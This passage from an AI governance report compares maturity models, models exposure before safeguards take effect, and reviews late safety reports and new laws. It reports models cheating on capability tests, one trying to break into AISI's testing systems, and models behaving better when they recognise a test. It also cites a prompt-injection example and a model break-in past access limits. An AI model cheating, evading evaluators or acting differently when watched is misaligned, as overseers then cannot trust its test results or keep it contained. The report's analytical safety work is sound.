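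- **AT1:** an assistant that the vendor fully controls
- **AT2:** a platform that uses the company's data but cannot run arbitrary code
- **AT3:** an agent that an employee builds without programming
- **AT4:** an agent that writes and runs code
- **AT5:** an agent that the company builds itself

Governance has four levels. At Level 0, a company doesn't recognise that AI agents bring distinct risks. At Level 1, it pilots agents without defined limits on their autonomy. At Level 2, it adds written policies, a named owner and human approval for high-impact decisions, but monitors agents only periodically. At Level 3, it monitors agents continuously and can pause them with a kill switch.

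The tiers and levels form a grid with green, yellow and red cells. Red means governance is too weak for the agent, and the company should either add agent-specific controls or reduce the agent's permissions and autonomy. "Don't operate in the red cells," said Ariel Fogel, who co-led the work. This is close to a stage rule, but it depends on the type of deployment rather than how close a model is to release. It is also only advice, which OWASP cannot enforce.

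The tiers are also only a rough guide to risk, because they combine what an agent can do with who built it. An agent built in-house that can only read the canteen menu belongs in AT5, while a purchased agent that runs code on company servers belongs in AT4.

Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from the Infocomm Media Development Authority, deals with access and autonomy more directly. It lists factors that affect the risk of each use, but it isn't a maturity model and doesn't score the organisation. Some factors concern the possible damage, such as whether an agent can reach sensitive data, change records or do something irreversible. Others concern how likely a mistake is, such as the complexity of the task and how freely the agent can choose its own steps. The list, which is not exhaustive, doesn't include the measured capability of the underlying model. Compliance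 is voluntary, although organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*.

Case studies in the framework show companies turning such factors into rules. Dayos, an automation company, scored each type of internal IT request by how bad a mistake would be, whether staff could undo it, and whether a person could realistically check each step. About 60% of requests, such as password resets, fell into a tier the agent handles without an engineer. For another 30%, the agent diagnoses the problem but an engineer must approve the fix. The agent is barred from the remaining 10%, which include security changes and updates to live systems.

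The drug company MSD bases its protections on how autonomous an agent is, sorting agents into five levels of agency. Agents at the lower levels get a light review, while those at the higher levels may need an architecture review and testing. MSD is also building a system that automatically enforces its policies while agents run, and won't enable the higher levels of autonomy until that system is in place.

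GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, used a stage rule for coding agents. It first gave them only to its own employees, for low-risk systems, and barred them from connecting to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for such connections. It started to extend access to other agencies, with outside contractors to follow, only after it had built central logging and a controlled way to make those connections.

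These companies expect to relax some controls as agents improve. Stability Solutions, which makes data infrastructure, has employees vet every outside message before it reaches the company's public-facing agent, but expects to drop this check once the agent is safer and more reliable. Dayos may automate some of the tasks it now forbids agents to do once safeguards have proved effective. A frontier safety framework usually works the other way, adding protections as a model becomes more capable. Both approaches can make sense because reliability and dangerous capability are different, but a new model may improve in both.

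The table compares the main schemes.

| Scheme | Who assesses, and on what evidence | What its protections depend on | Does it forbid any use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud Security Alliance | The company, from logs, settings and records | The target level the company chooses | No |
| McKinsey | McKinsey, from survey answers | Nothing binding | No |
| MITRE | An assessment team, from a set of questions | Nothing binding | No |
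| Credo AI (vendor), described by Sanders | The company, with a self-assessment | Nothing binding | No |
| OWASP grid for agents | The company, for each agent | Type of deployment, including some limits on access | It advises against the red cells |
| IMDA guidance | The company, for each use | Autonomy, access and the possible damage | No, but companies can set their own limits |

### Risk frameworks and certificates

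The AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has no maturity levels, though people often group it with maturity models. It organises risk management under four headings: govern, map, measure and manage. The Cloud Security Alliance says that NIST describes which risks to manage and how to organise the work, while the Alliance describes what a security programme looks like at each stage of development.

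NIST's framework advises organisations to stop developing or using a system that poses unacceptable risks until they can manage those risks. A company could treat dangerous capability as a reason to stop. But the framework is voluntary and lets each company decide how much risk is unacceptable, so it doesn't set a capability threshold.

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for AI management systems, the policies, responsibilities and reviews through which an organisation controls its use of AI. An outside auditor can certify that an organisation meets the standard. Certification has some force that a self-assessment lacks, because a company can lose its certificate and a customer can require one in a contract. But the certificate covers the management system, not how dangerous a model is. A certified company could move to a much more powerful model and keep its certificate, as long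 as it followed its own procedure for the change.

### When the supplier replaces the model

Suppose an insurer buys an assistant that summarises claims and drafts letters. The assistant can read customer records but can't change them, and a claims handler checks every letter before sending it. The insurer is at Level 3 in all of the Alliance's categories. It approves the assistant in June as an AT2 system under OWASP's scheme.

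In September the supplier replaces the underlying model with a far stronger one that can find and exploit unknown software flaws. The assistant looks the same and has the same permissions.

| Scheme | Score after the change | Duty that the change creates |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud Security Alliance | Still Level 3 | None directly, but the insurer's own rules may require it to approve the new model |
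| McKinsey, MITRE and Credo AI | No change | None |
| OWASP grid for agents | Still AT2, with the same level of governance | None, unless the new version can also run code |
| IMDA guidance | No organisational score | A recommended review of the change |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Certificate still valid | The insurer must follow its own procedure for changes |

The insurer's first difficulty is noticing the change. If it connects directly to a developer's model, it may be able to keep using one version until the developer retires it. But if the assistant is a feature inside a larger software product, the supplier may decide when the model changes. Some companies assign a team to watch for changes. At the accounting firm PwC Singapore, the team that built a report-drafting system monitors for model changes and manages the updates, so end users don't have to.

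Suppose the insurer does notice and follows IMDA's advice, which lists model updates among the triggers for a change review and suggests that they may need a full governance review. The staff go through the risk factors again. The assistant still reads the same records and can't alter them, and a person still checks each letter. Since every answer is the same as in June, the insurer could reasonably conclude that the same controls are enough. The update has triggered a review, but the review may not pick up the new hacking ability.

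IMDA also recommends testing agents before and after deployment. The tests check whether an agent completes its task, follows company policy, uses the right tools and handles errors. The tests are useful, but a more capable model may do better on them, and the insurer could take the results as reassurance.

The risk may well have changed. A claimant might, for example, hide an instruction in a document telling the assistant to collect other customers' files. The old model might try and fail, while the new one might find a flaw in the records system that lets it through. But the new model might also be better at recognising the trick, and it will probably make fewer mistakes in ordinary letters. The total risk could rise or fall, and the insurer's maturity scores would be the same in both cases.

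The human check may also get weaker. IMDA warns that automation bias, the tendency to trust automated systems too much, is a bigger concern with more capable agents. A claims handler who has found no errors in 200 letters may only glance at the next one. IMDA suggests tracking how often people override an agent and how long they take to respond. This could reveal the problem even if nobody had noticed the change of model.

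If the new model can bypass the limits on the assistant's access, the insurer is exposed from September, whatever its maturity level. A stronger programme might shorten the exposure by detecting the problem sooner.

### Should buyers have to test for dangerous capabilities?

Even developers struggle to determine clearly whether a model can help someone make a virus, so it would be unreasonable to expect an insurer to do so. It would also be wasteful for thousands of customers to repeat the same tests.

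However, a customer can test things that the developer can't. City Developments Limited, a Singapore property company, wanted to know whether its AI system would show employees data they weren't entitled to see. Knovel Engineering, an AI consultancy, tested the system with seven user accounts across four areas of the business. They used indirect questions and tried to exploit the system's helpfulness, then compared the answers with those given to authorised users. The model's developer couldn't have run this test in advance, because the result depended on City Developments' data and permissions.

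A model's access also limits many of the ordinary harms it can cause. Even a weak model can delete a database if it has permission, and withholding information from a strong model prevents it from leaking that information. Terminal 3, a data privacy company, keeps salaries and bank details inside secure hardware and gives its payroll agent only reference codes. The hardware also blocks any action outside the limits that the human resources director approved, including a ceiling on the total payment. Provided the hardware is secure, these protections don't require Terminal 3 to know how capable the model is.

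This argument is a good defence of maturity models and access rules for most of the harms companies face, such as leaked files and wrong payments. It is weaker for models that are good at hacking, because a limit on access protects a company only if the model can't get around it. The models behind the Hugging Face break-in got around their limits, but they were running with reduced safeguards, so an ordinary office assistant might not do the same. Even so, access can't be assessed completely separately from capability.

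Buyers therefore need some information about capability, even if someone else produces it. The insurer would want to know whether the new model could defeat the controls it relied on in June. The developer's system card might help, and IMDA recommends that companies ask outside suppliers to disclose what their agents can do. But the company that sells the insurer its assistant may not have built the model, so the insurer may need a contract that requires the seller to pass on the developer's findings and give notice before changing models.

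## When does a capability trigger fire too late?

Customers who rely on a developer's findings about a model need them in time. Under a capability rule, the developer has to notice a dangerous ability, confirm it and install safeguards while its models keep improving. A short calculation shows how long people could use a dangerous model before its safeguards are ready.

### A simple timing model

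The clock starts when the developer's best model reaches the early warning level, where preparation should begin. In the worst case this happens just after an assessment, so nobody notices until the next one. The time until the safeguards are working is then:

delay = interval between assessments + time to assess + time to install safeguards

During the delay, the model gets closer to the level that the developer considers dangerous. If its ability doubles at a steady rate, the early warning margin buys this much time:

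lead time = doubling time × log<sub>2</sub>(margin)

The number of doublings between the two levels is the log<sub>2</sub> of the margin, so a twofold margin is one doubling and a fourfold margin is two. The exposure period is the delay minus the lead time, or zero if the lead time is longer than the delay.

The numbers in this example are hypothetical. Assessments start every 90 days and take 21 days, and safeguards take another 60 days to install, so the delay is 171 days. The margin is a factor of two, the model's ability doubles every 105 days, and employees always use the newest version.

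| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The model reaches the early warning level, just after an assessment |
| 90 | The next assessment begins |
| 105 | The model reaches the dangerous level |
| 111 | The assessment ends, and staff start installing safeguards |
| 171 | The safeguards are working |

The exposure period is 66 days, even though the developer kept to its schedule. The assessment didn't start late, since the model was still below the dangerous level on day 90 and crossed it during testing.

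This is the worst case. If the model is equally likely to reach the early warning level at any point between assessments, the average exposure is about 24 days, and about a quarter of the time there is no exposure. If ability doubles twice as fast, every 52.5 days, the worst case rises to 118.5 days and the average to 73.5. Even if an assessment took place just as the model reached the warning level, there would be 28.5 days of exposure.

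The next table changes the example in different ways.

| Change | Delay (days) | Lead time (days) | Worst-case exposure (days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 171 | 105 | 66 |
| Ability doubles every 52.5 days | 171 | 52.5 | 118.5 |
| Assessments every 180 days | 261 | 105 | 156 |
| Safeguards built in advance, five days to install | 116 | 105 | 11 |
| Fourfold margin | 171 | 210 | 0 |
| Fourfold margin, ability doubles every 52.5 days | 171 | 105 | 66 |

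When progress is twice as fast, the developer has to square its margin to get the same lead time. To remove the exposure completely, it would need a margin of about 3 with the slower doubling time and almost 10 with the faster one. A margin that wide would cause many false alarms, and the developer would spend heavily preparing for models that were nowhere near dangerous. Building safeguards early looks better in this example, because it removes 55 days of exposure without anyone having to predict how fast ability will grow.

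The formula treats progress as smooth, but developers often release models that are much better than the last one. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, writes that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete about half of the software tasks that take a person five hours. Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months later, in early 2026, and METR's estimate for it on the same measure was about twelve hours. Both numbers are uncertain, but a jump of that size would carry a model past a twofold margin in one step. The lead time would then be zero, and the exposure could last the full 171 days.

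Google DeepMind's framework leaves the problem of late triggers largely unresolved. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gives the company a score of 10% for how often it tests, because the framework refers to a "safety buffer" without explaining how large the buffer is or how it determines when tests happen. The paper also criticises rules that call for a new test when staff notice a jump in ability, because by then the jump may be too big for safeguards to catch up.

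### How fast does a dangerous ability grow?

Nobody publishes a reliable doubling time for the ability to make a virus or break into a power station. The best-known substitute is METR's task time horizon. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR staff estimate how long skilled people need for each task in a set, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. They then find the task length at which they predict a model will succeed half the time. A five-hour horizon describes the difficulty of the tasks, not how long the model can work alone.

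The doubling time depends on the period measured. In January 2026, METR (2026) calculated that the horizon had doubled every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. In November, Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) put the doubling time at four months. The example's 105 days is therefore a reasonable middle value. The 52.5-day case is also worth taking seriously because METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that progress there had roughly doubled in speed.

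These estimates of the doubling time seem fairly robust. METR treats the time humans take to complete each task as exact, although some tasks have few or no successful human attempts. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for that uncertainty and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. In the example, this would change the exposure by about ten days in either direction.

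The horizon estimates are less certain. ErnestScribbler found that a systematic error as large as the variation between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3. Suppose a developer defines the dangerous level by the hours an expert would need for a real attack, but its tests understate the model's horizon by that factor. When the model appears to be halfway to that level, it is already 15% past it, and the exposure would be about 192 days instead of 66. A developer that knows the speed of progress fairly well can therefore still be badly late if it misjudges its model's current horizon.

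The same proportional increase in time horizon may be harder to achieve at some lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AIs on 228 tasks. For AI systems, tasks that take people 2 minutes are almost as hard as those that take 30 minutes. Above that range, difficulty rises roughly in line with the logarithm of human time. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A twofold margin set in the range where difficulty barely rises might last only a few weeks. Today's leading models are well past that range, but tests of a specific dangerous skill could have similar ranges.

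Critics also doubt that the horizon closely reflects real work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares forecasts derived from METR's measure with data on how people use AI inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the forecasts are 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. He adds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than forecast. If dangerous abilities grow at that slower rate, developers have more time than the example suggests.

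For hacking, though, METR's measure may be the better guide. Reinforcement learning has improved models most where a computer can check the answer, as Newsroom America notes, and a computer can often check quickly whether an attack on software works. Laboratory work is slower to confirm and depends on practical skill, so the measure is probably a poorer guide to biological weapons.

### What a release gate changes

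The exposure period in the example starts with internal use. A developer can avoid exposing the public during this period with a release gate, which forbids release until staff have finished the assessment and the safeguards are working. OpenAI's rule for High models is largely a release gate.

If the gate holds, the public's exposure is zero. The company can still be exposed for up to 66 days, but only its own staff, outside testers and agents working on its systems use the model during that time. This greatly reduces threats that involve a malicious customer, since strangers can't ask the model for help with a weapon. The gate protects less against theft of the model or misbehaviour by the model itself. The Hugging Face break-in, for example, happened during internal testing.

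A gate also means that slow testing delays the launch instead of leaving the public exposed for longer. If the developer in the example starts its assessment when the model is finished, it has to wait 81 days to launch. The gap between Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 was roughly 75 days. At that pace, the next model would be ready before the previous one had cleared the gate, and managers would have a strong reason to ask for quicker tests.

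Developers can shorten the wait by testing during training and building safeguards ahead of time. But if they rush and wrongly clear a dangerous model, the whole delay happens after release. In the example, people could use the model for 90 days before the next assessment and another 81 before safeguards were ready.

### How much time developers have in practice

Frontier models now come out every few months. Between August 2025 and April 2026, METR added results for five OpenAI models in the GPT-5 series, about one every two months, though not all were big advances. It lists GPT-5.5 among the models it hasn't measured. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI explained that advances in reasoning let it improve models with less training, and so release them more often. It concluded that it needed tests quick enough to keep up, and occasional deeper studies to check that those tests were still valid.

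Less public information is available on how long testers get. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given staff and outside groups only days to test some of its latest models, compared with several months for earlier ones. That report is more than a year and a half old and is weak evidence of OpenAI's current practice. But it shows that a leading company was willing to shorten its testing sharply while its models became more capable.

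Outside testers have the same problem. METR had a limited window to test Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026. It added a result, labelled "early", to its public page on 8 May.

A time horizon evaluation usually takes METR at least one to two weeks. Its staff first set up access to the model and try it on a small group of tasks, to choose suitable tools and fix problems unrelated to its ability. They then run the model six times on each task in a larger set, for about 1,000 runs. In theory these take a day, but equipment breaks and some tasks turn out to be faulty. Reviewers also have to check suspicious runs for cheating. METR doesn't have enough staff to test every notable model.

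The 21 days in the example is therefore plausible for one good set of tests and a decision about the results, but far too short for a laboratory trial like the one on biological weapons that Anthropic supported. Outsiders may wait longer to see the results, since developers sometimes publish a system card after the model is in use.

Sixty days to install safeguards may be optimistic when a company has to invent them first. In October 2024, Anthropic was still developing its ASL-3 safeguards against misuse. It planned four layers: access controls, real-time filters, slower monitoring of conversations, and a rapid response to new ways around the protections. The company switched on ASL-3 about seven months later. If installation took 210 days, the worst-case exposure in the example would be 216 days. But Anthropic did most of this work before it had found any model to be dangerous, so it could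 switch on ASL-3 as a precaution.

The margin is the least certain quantity. Anthropic's first policy called for a sixfold buffer, measured by the scale of training rather than directly by ability. Anthropic later gave an example of a normal year in which effective compute grows ninefold. At that rate, a sixfold increase takes about 298 days, which would have covered both the 171-day delay and the 261-day delay that results from testing every six months. If progress ran at double speed, the same buffer would last only 149 days, leaving 22 days uncovered with the shorter testing interval and 112 with the longer one.

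In practice, Anthropic couldn't confirm that it had this buffer, and relied on observation and rough predictions instead. In October 2024 it thought this posed little risk as long as abilities improved smoothly with scale, but said numerical predictions might become necessary later. The shift OpenAI described, towards new abilities from less training, makes this harder. A developer has to estimate the efficiency gains that count towards effective compute, and it may underestimate a new method that suddenly makes a model much better at one task.

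### Saturated tests

Giving testers another month won't help much if their tests are too easy. Once a model passes nearly every task in a test, the test is saturated, and repeating it can't show how much more the model can do. Without that measurement, the developer can't rely on an early warning margin.

METR had reached this point by early 2026. Only 31 of its 228 tasks took people eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those and estimated the times for the rest. In May it warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. For Opus 4.6, Cotra gives a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that range is more than three and a half doublings above the bottom, so at 105 days per doubling, METR could not tell a model from one a year ahead of it.

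Developers have had similar trouble with their own thresholds. In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.6 was below its old threshold for automating AI research, but said that confidently ruling out that a model had crossed it was getting harder and required more subjective judgement than it wanted. It had already promised to write a sabotage risk report for every frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. This avoided some of the delay, because the report didn't depend on finding that the model had crossed the threshold.

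Harder tests can make it possible to compare models again. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's work in November. Newsroom America reports that the update added much longer tasks and some that call for judgement. In one task, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff didn't find any of the designs useful. Even so, the best models moved from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" in about a year.

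But these tests are slow because METR's researchers have to read each proposed evaluation and judge whether it is any good, whereas a computer can score a coding task. A developer that replaces a saturated test with one of these may get a better answer but wait longer for it. The change could still be worthwhile if the better test lets the developer set an earlier and more accurate warning level.

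### Models that recognise tests

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found a different problem. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended. The model may not have been sure it was being tested, or behaved differently as a result, but testers have less reason to trust that its behavior in tests shows what it will do in ordinary use.

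Anthropic has tried to measure when a model's awareness of being tested affects its behaviour. Its researchers used tools that read the model's internal activity, and an AI judge scored each test transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the awareness seemed to shape an actual choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic doesn't say whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, readers can't correct the test results for the effect of awareness.

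In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put a related model, Claude Fable 5.2, in a situation designed to tempt it to cheat. Opening the prompt with a sentence saying that this was a benchmark of agent behaviour cut the cheating rate from 34% to 7%. The same sentence barely affected Fable 5.1 (57% to 53%). peralice did the work in a couple of days, in a single test environment, and calls it very tentative. If the pattern is general, running more tests that models can easily recognise would only give more evidence that they behave well when tested.

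This matters most for rules that depend on how a model behaves, such as Anthropic's misalignment threshold or a review before internal use. Behaving well in a test doesn't hide a model's ability to write malware. The model would have to perform badly on purpose, and the results from AISI, cheema and peralice don't show that it does.

Cheating is a more immediate problem in capability tests. AISI found attempted cheating in all its capability evaluations. A setup mistake made one cybersecurity test impossible, and the model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's testing systems, which set off a security alert. Successful cheating can make a model look more capable than it is, so testers need time to find and remove it.

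More realistic tests may make it harder for models to recognize that they are being tested. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, placed four models in a simulation of a research assistant's job at an AI company. The models did little better than chance at telling the tests from real use. All four date from 2025, so the same simulation might not fool a model like Mythos 5.2. Still, the study suggests that recognition depends on the test's design as well as the model, and that testers could use extra time to make tests more like ordinary work.

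Developers also use the models to help build the tests. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the research organisation Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), reports that Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex both helped debug the systems used to evaluate them. This speeds up assessment, which shortens the delay in the timing model. But it also gives a misaligned model a chance to tamper with its own test, so staff have to spend some of the time saved checking its work.

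## Have models been released before their assessments were finished or published?

A release gate protects the public only if the developer finishes its tests before launch, and outsiders can check that only if the developer publishes the results. When a company releases a model without a safety report, outsiders can't tell on launch day whether it skipped the tests or ran them without publishing the results. If it skipped them, people are using a model whose dangers nobody has measured.

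The best-known cases of 2025 all involve late or missing reports. None proves that a company launched a model without testing it, but the evidence of testing before launch is much weaker in some cases than in others.

| Model | Launch in 2025 | First safety report | Developer's explanation | What the evidence shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's deep research | 2 February | 25 February | It tested the model before launch, and again before wider release | Late publication |
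| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March | 16 April | It tested before launch; a full report would follow general release | Late publication; unclear whether tests for dangerous abilities were complete |
| OpenAI's GPT-4.1 | 14 April | No system card | GPT-4.1 is "not a frontier model" | No publication; unclear which tests OpenAI ran |
| xAI's Grok 4 | 9 July | Card dated 20 August | None from xAI; an adviser said it had run tests | Late publication; no details of testing before launch |

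### OpenAI's deep research and GPT-4.1

Deep research is an agent that searches the web and writes long reports. OpenAI first offered it to subscribers paying $200 a month. OpenAI published its system card 23 days later, on the day it extended the tool to subscribers paying $20 a month (Willison, 2025, *Deep research System Card*).

OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025) reports that the company completed safety testing, evaluations under its Preparedness Framework and governance reviews before the first launch. It then did more human probing and automated testing of selected risks before widening access. If this account is right, OpenAI met its own requirements for release on time and was late only in publishing. The first subscribers did use a model OpenAI was still learning about, but testing further before each expansion is a sensible way to run a limited release.

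A safety report can also appear on time but contain benchmark results for a different version of the model from the one deployed. OpenAI drew criticism for such a report in December 2024, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report* (2025).

OpenAI did not publish a system card for GPT-4.1, saying that the model was not at the frontier. Its reasoning models o3 and o4-mini beat GPT-4.1 on many benchmarks. But OpenAI also advertised GPT-4.1 as more capable than GPT-4o, whose safety evaluation had found some risks below the level that would block release. Kahn and Nolan (2025), in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*, point out that without a system card, nobody outside OpenAI could tell whether GPT-4.1's improvements had raised its risks past that level. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, a policy group, told TechCrunch that the better performance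 made a system card more important.

OpenAI's explanation is partly convincing, because assessing a stronger model gives a developer some reason to think a weaker one is safe. The argument works best when the stronger model is better at everything dangerous and its safeguards are no stronger than the weaker model's. OpenAI didn't publish such an argument for GPT-4.1, but two days after the launch it published a safety report for o3 and o4-mini, which gives some indirect evidence about what its less capable models could do.

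### Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro as its most capable model before publishing a safety report on it. On 2 April, a spokesperson told Fortune that the company had done "internal development evaluations and assurance evaluations" before release and that a report was on its way (Nolan and Kahn, 2025, *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*). Two weeks later Google published the six-page *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), in which it promised a detailed technical report once the 2.5 series was generally available, and separate reports on dangerous capabilities at regular intervals.

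Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, suggested two explanations for Google's thin model card. Google might still have been testing the model, or it might have finished and adopted a policy of withholding results until every Google user had the model. Kahn and Nolan report that he found the first possibility worrying because the card lacked important results, such as those from attempts to trick the model into giving instructions for biological weapons.

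Google's statement doesn't settle this. Google's later technical report, *Gemini 2.5* (2025), describes baseline assurance evaluations as covering matters such as content policies and unfair bias, and describes the tests for dangerous capabilities under a separate heading. The spokesperson could have meant both kinds of test or only the first.

The technical report came out in June, about three months after launch. Google concluded that no version up to 17 June had reached any of its critical capability levels. But the model had crossed the early warning threshold for help with cyberattacks, having solved 6 of the 12 hard challenges in a new test of hacking skills. Google said it was testing cyber abilities more often and speeding up work on safeguards in response.

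The alert appears to have worked as Google intended, but the report doesn't include the date it went off. If the March version set it off, the public used the model for up to three months before learning that Google had begun preparing for more dangerous capabilities. If only a later version did, the delay was shorter.

That August, 60 British lawmakers accused Google of breaking a promise made at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul to report on its models' abilities and risks. Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*, reports that they asked Google to define deployment as when a model becomes publicly accessible. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments and that testers including the UK AI Security Institute had examined Gemini 2.5. The disagreement was partly about when the report was due. Google had tied its full report to general availability,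 but the public had been using the "preview" since March.

### xAI's Grok 4

Elon Musk presented Grok 4 on 9 July 2025 as better than "Ph.D. level in everything", according to Axios' *xAI debuts Grok 4* (2025). xAI published no safety report with it and didn't answer Fortune's questions about whether one existed. Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, said the company had tested for dangerous capabilities, but he gave no results, according to Nolan's *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports* (2025). Samuel Marks, a researcher at xAI's competitor Anthropic, called the lack of reporting reckless. He argued that Google and OpenAI at least did some safety assessment before deployment and documented it, according to Futurism.

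Six weeks after Grok 4's release in July, xAI published test results that would have been useful at launch. In a test of practical virology, the version on Grok's website answered 71% of questions correctly, compared with 22.1% for human experts. It also beat experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) calls expert-level biology the area of highest concern, and describes filters, used on all of xAI's products, that block requests for help with biological and chemical weapons.

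The card covers the versions available in August and gives no dates for the tests or the filters. If the filters were working on 9 July, only the card was late. If xAI added them in August, people had access for up to 42 days to a model that outperformed virologists on this test and lacked a safeguard xAI thought necessary. An anonymous researcher who tried Grok 4 in July reported finding "no meaningful safety guardrails", which makes the second possibility more plausible, though one person's informal tests are weak evidence. xAI has since issued more cards, including the *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026).

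### The GPT-4o update that passed its tests

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update that made GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, excessively flattering. The new version validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI had completed its usual checks. Its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with harm by malicious users. Staff had discussed flattery for some time and were researching emotional reliance, but the release process tested for neither. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because the automated tests looked good and a small group of users liked it.

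That user trial was badly suited to finding this fault, since people often enjoy flattery. OpenAI also suspected that users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it had added as a training signal, helped cause the problem. Like the trial, those ratings favoured a model that pleased people.

Nothing triggered an assessment for this kind of harm, so nobody had skipped or hidden a required one. A capability threshold wouldn't have triggered one either, because the update didn't give GPT-4o a dangerous new ability.

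OpenAI finished the rollout on Friday, saw by Sunday that something was wrong, and changed the model's instructions that night. On Monday it started restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours. It then added tests for flattery and promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and personality as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence was a tester's impression and the metrics looked good. Such problems had not been grounds for blocking a launch before, and OpenAI made the change only after the update could have affected hundreds of millions of people.

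### What the law now requires

In 2025 the companies' promises to publish were voluntary, but some are now legal duties. The companies made these promises at the White House in July 2023, through the G7 that October, and in Seoul in May 2024.

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations and puts its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Those developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. Before or when they deploy a new or substantially modified model, they must also publish a report that summarizes their catastrophic risk assessments and the results. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), leaves each developer to set its own capability thresholds and safeguards.

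Under SB 53, a developer deploys a model when it makes the model available to a third party for use, so calling a launch a "preview" would probably not have excused Google's three-week delay. The law makes an exception for access given mainly to develop or evaluate a model, and a company might try to claim that exception for a preview. Whether the law covered GPT-4.1 would have depended on how much computing power OpenAI used to train it, not on how it compared with o3.

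Under the law's separate rule for internal use, a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from that use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. These summaries are exempt from public records requests. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovering them, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

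The definition of "critical" is narrow, and even the Hugging Face break-in might not meet it. Most of the incidents it covers involve death, injury or a catastrophe. The exception is when a model, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, and after later amendments it is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. It largely follows California in using training compute and revenue to decide which developers it covers, but it gives them only 72 hours to report a safety incident.

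The compute threshold in the EU's AI Act is a tenth of California's. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching it, or of learning that a model will reach it, so this duty can begin during training. The Commission can also impose the same duties because of a model's abilities or reach, and one factor it considers is whether the model has 10,000 registered business users in the EU. Wide adoption can therefore lead to new duties for a model's developer, which few laws provide for.

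These duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. Developers can follow a voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply. Companies that sign its safety chapter must give the EU's AI Office a report by the time they put a model on the European market. They can take up to 15 more working days if they first supply an interim version. The AI Office receives the full report, but the public may see only a summary.

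The Act also has rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment and credit scoring. These rules apply based on what a system does, regardless of how capable the model is. In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing them.

| Law | Status in December 2026 | What brings duties on | Internal use | When reports are due |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force | Training compute and revenue, then public release | Confidential summary, normally every three months | Model report by release; incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at immediate risk |
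| New York's RAISE Act | Due to take effect on 1 January 2027 | Training compute and revenue, then public release | Developers must cover it in their frameworks | Model report by release; incidents within 72 hours |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | In force for general-purpose models | Training compute, or the Commission's judgement of ability and reach; separate rules for high-risk uses | The Code calls for assessment during development, but the Act mainly covers models put on the market | Notice within two weeks of the compute threshold; model report by market launch; incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity |

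### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

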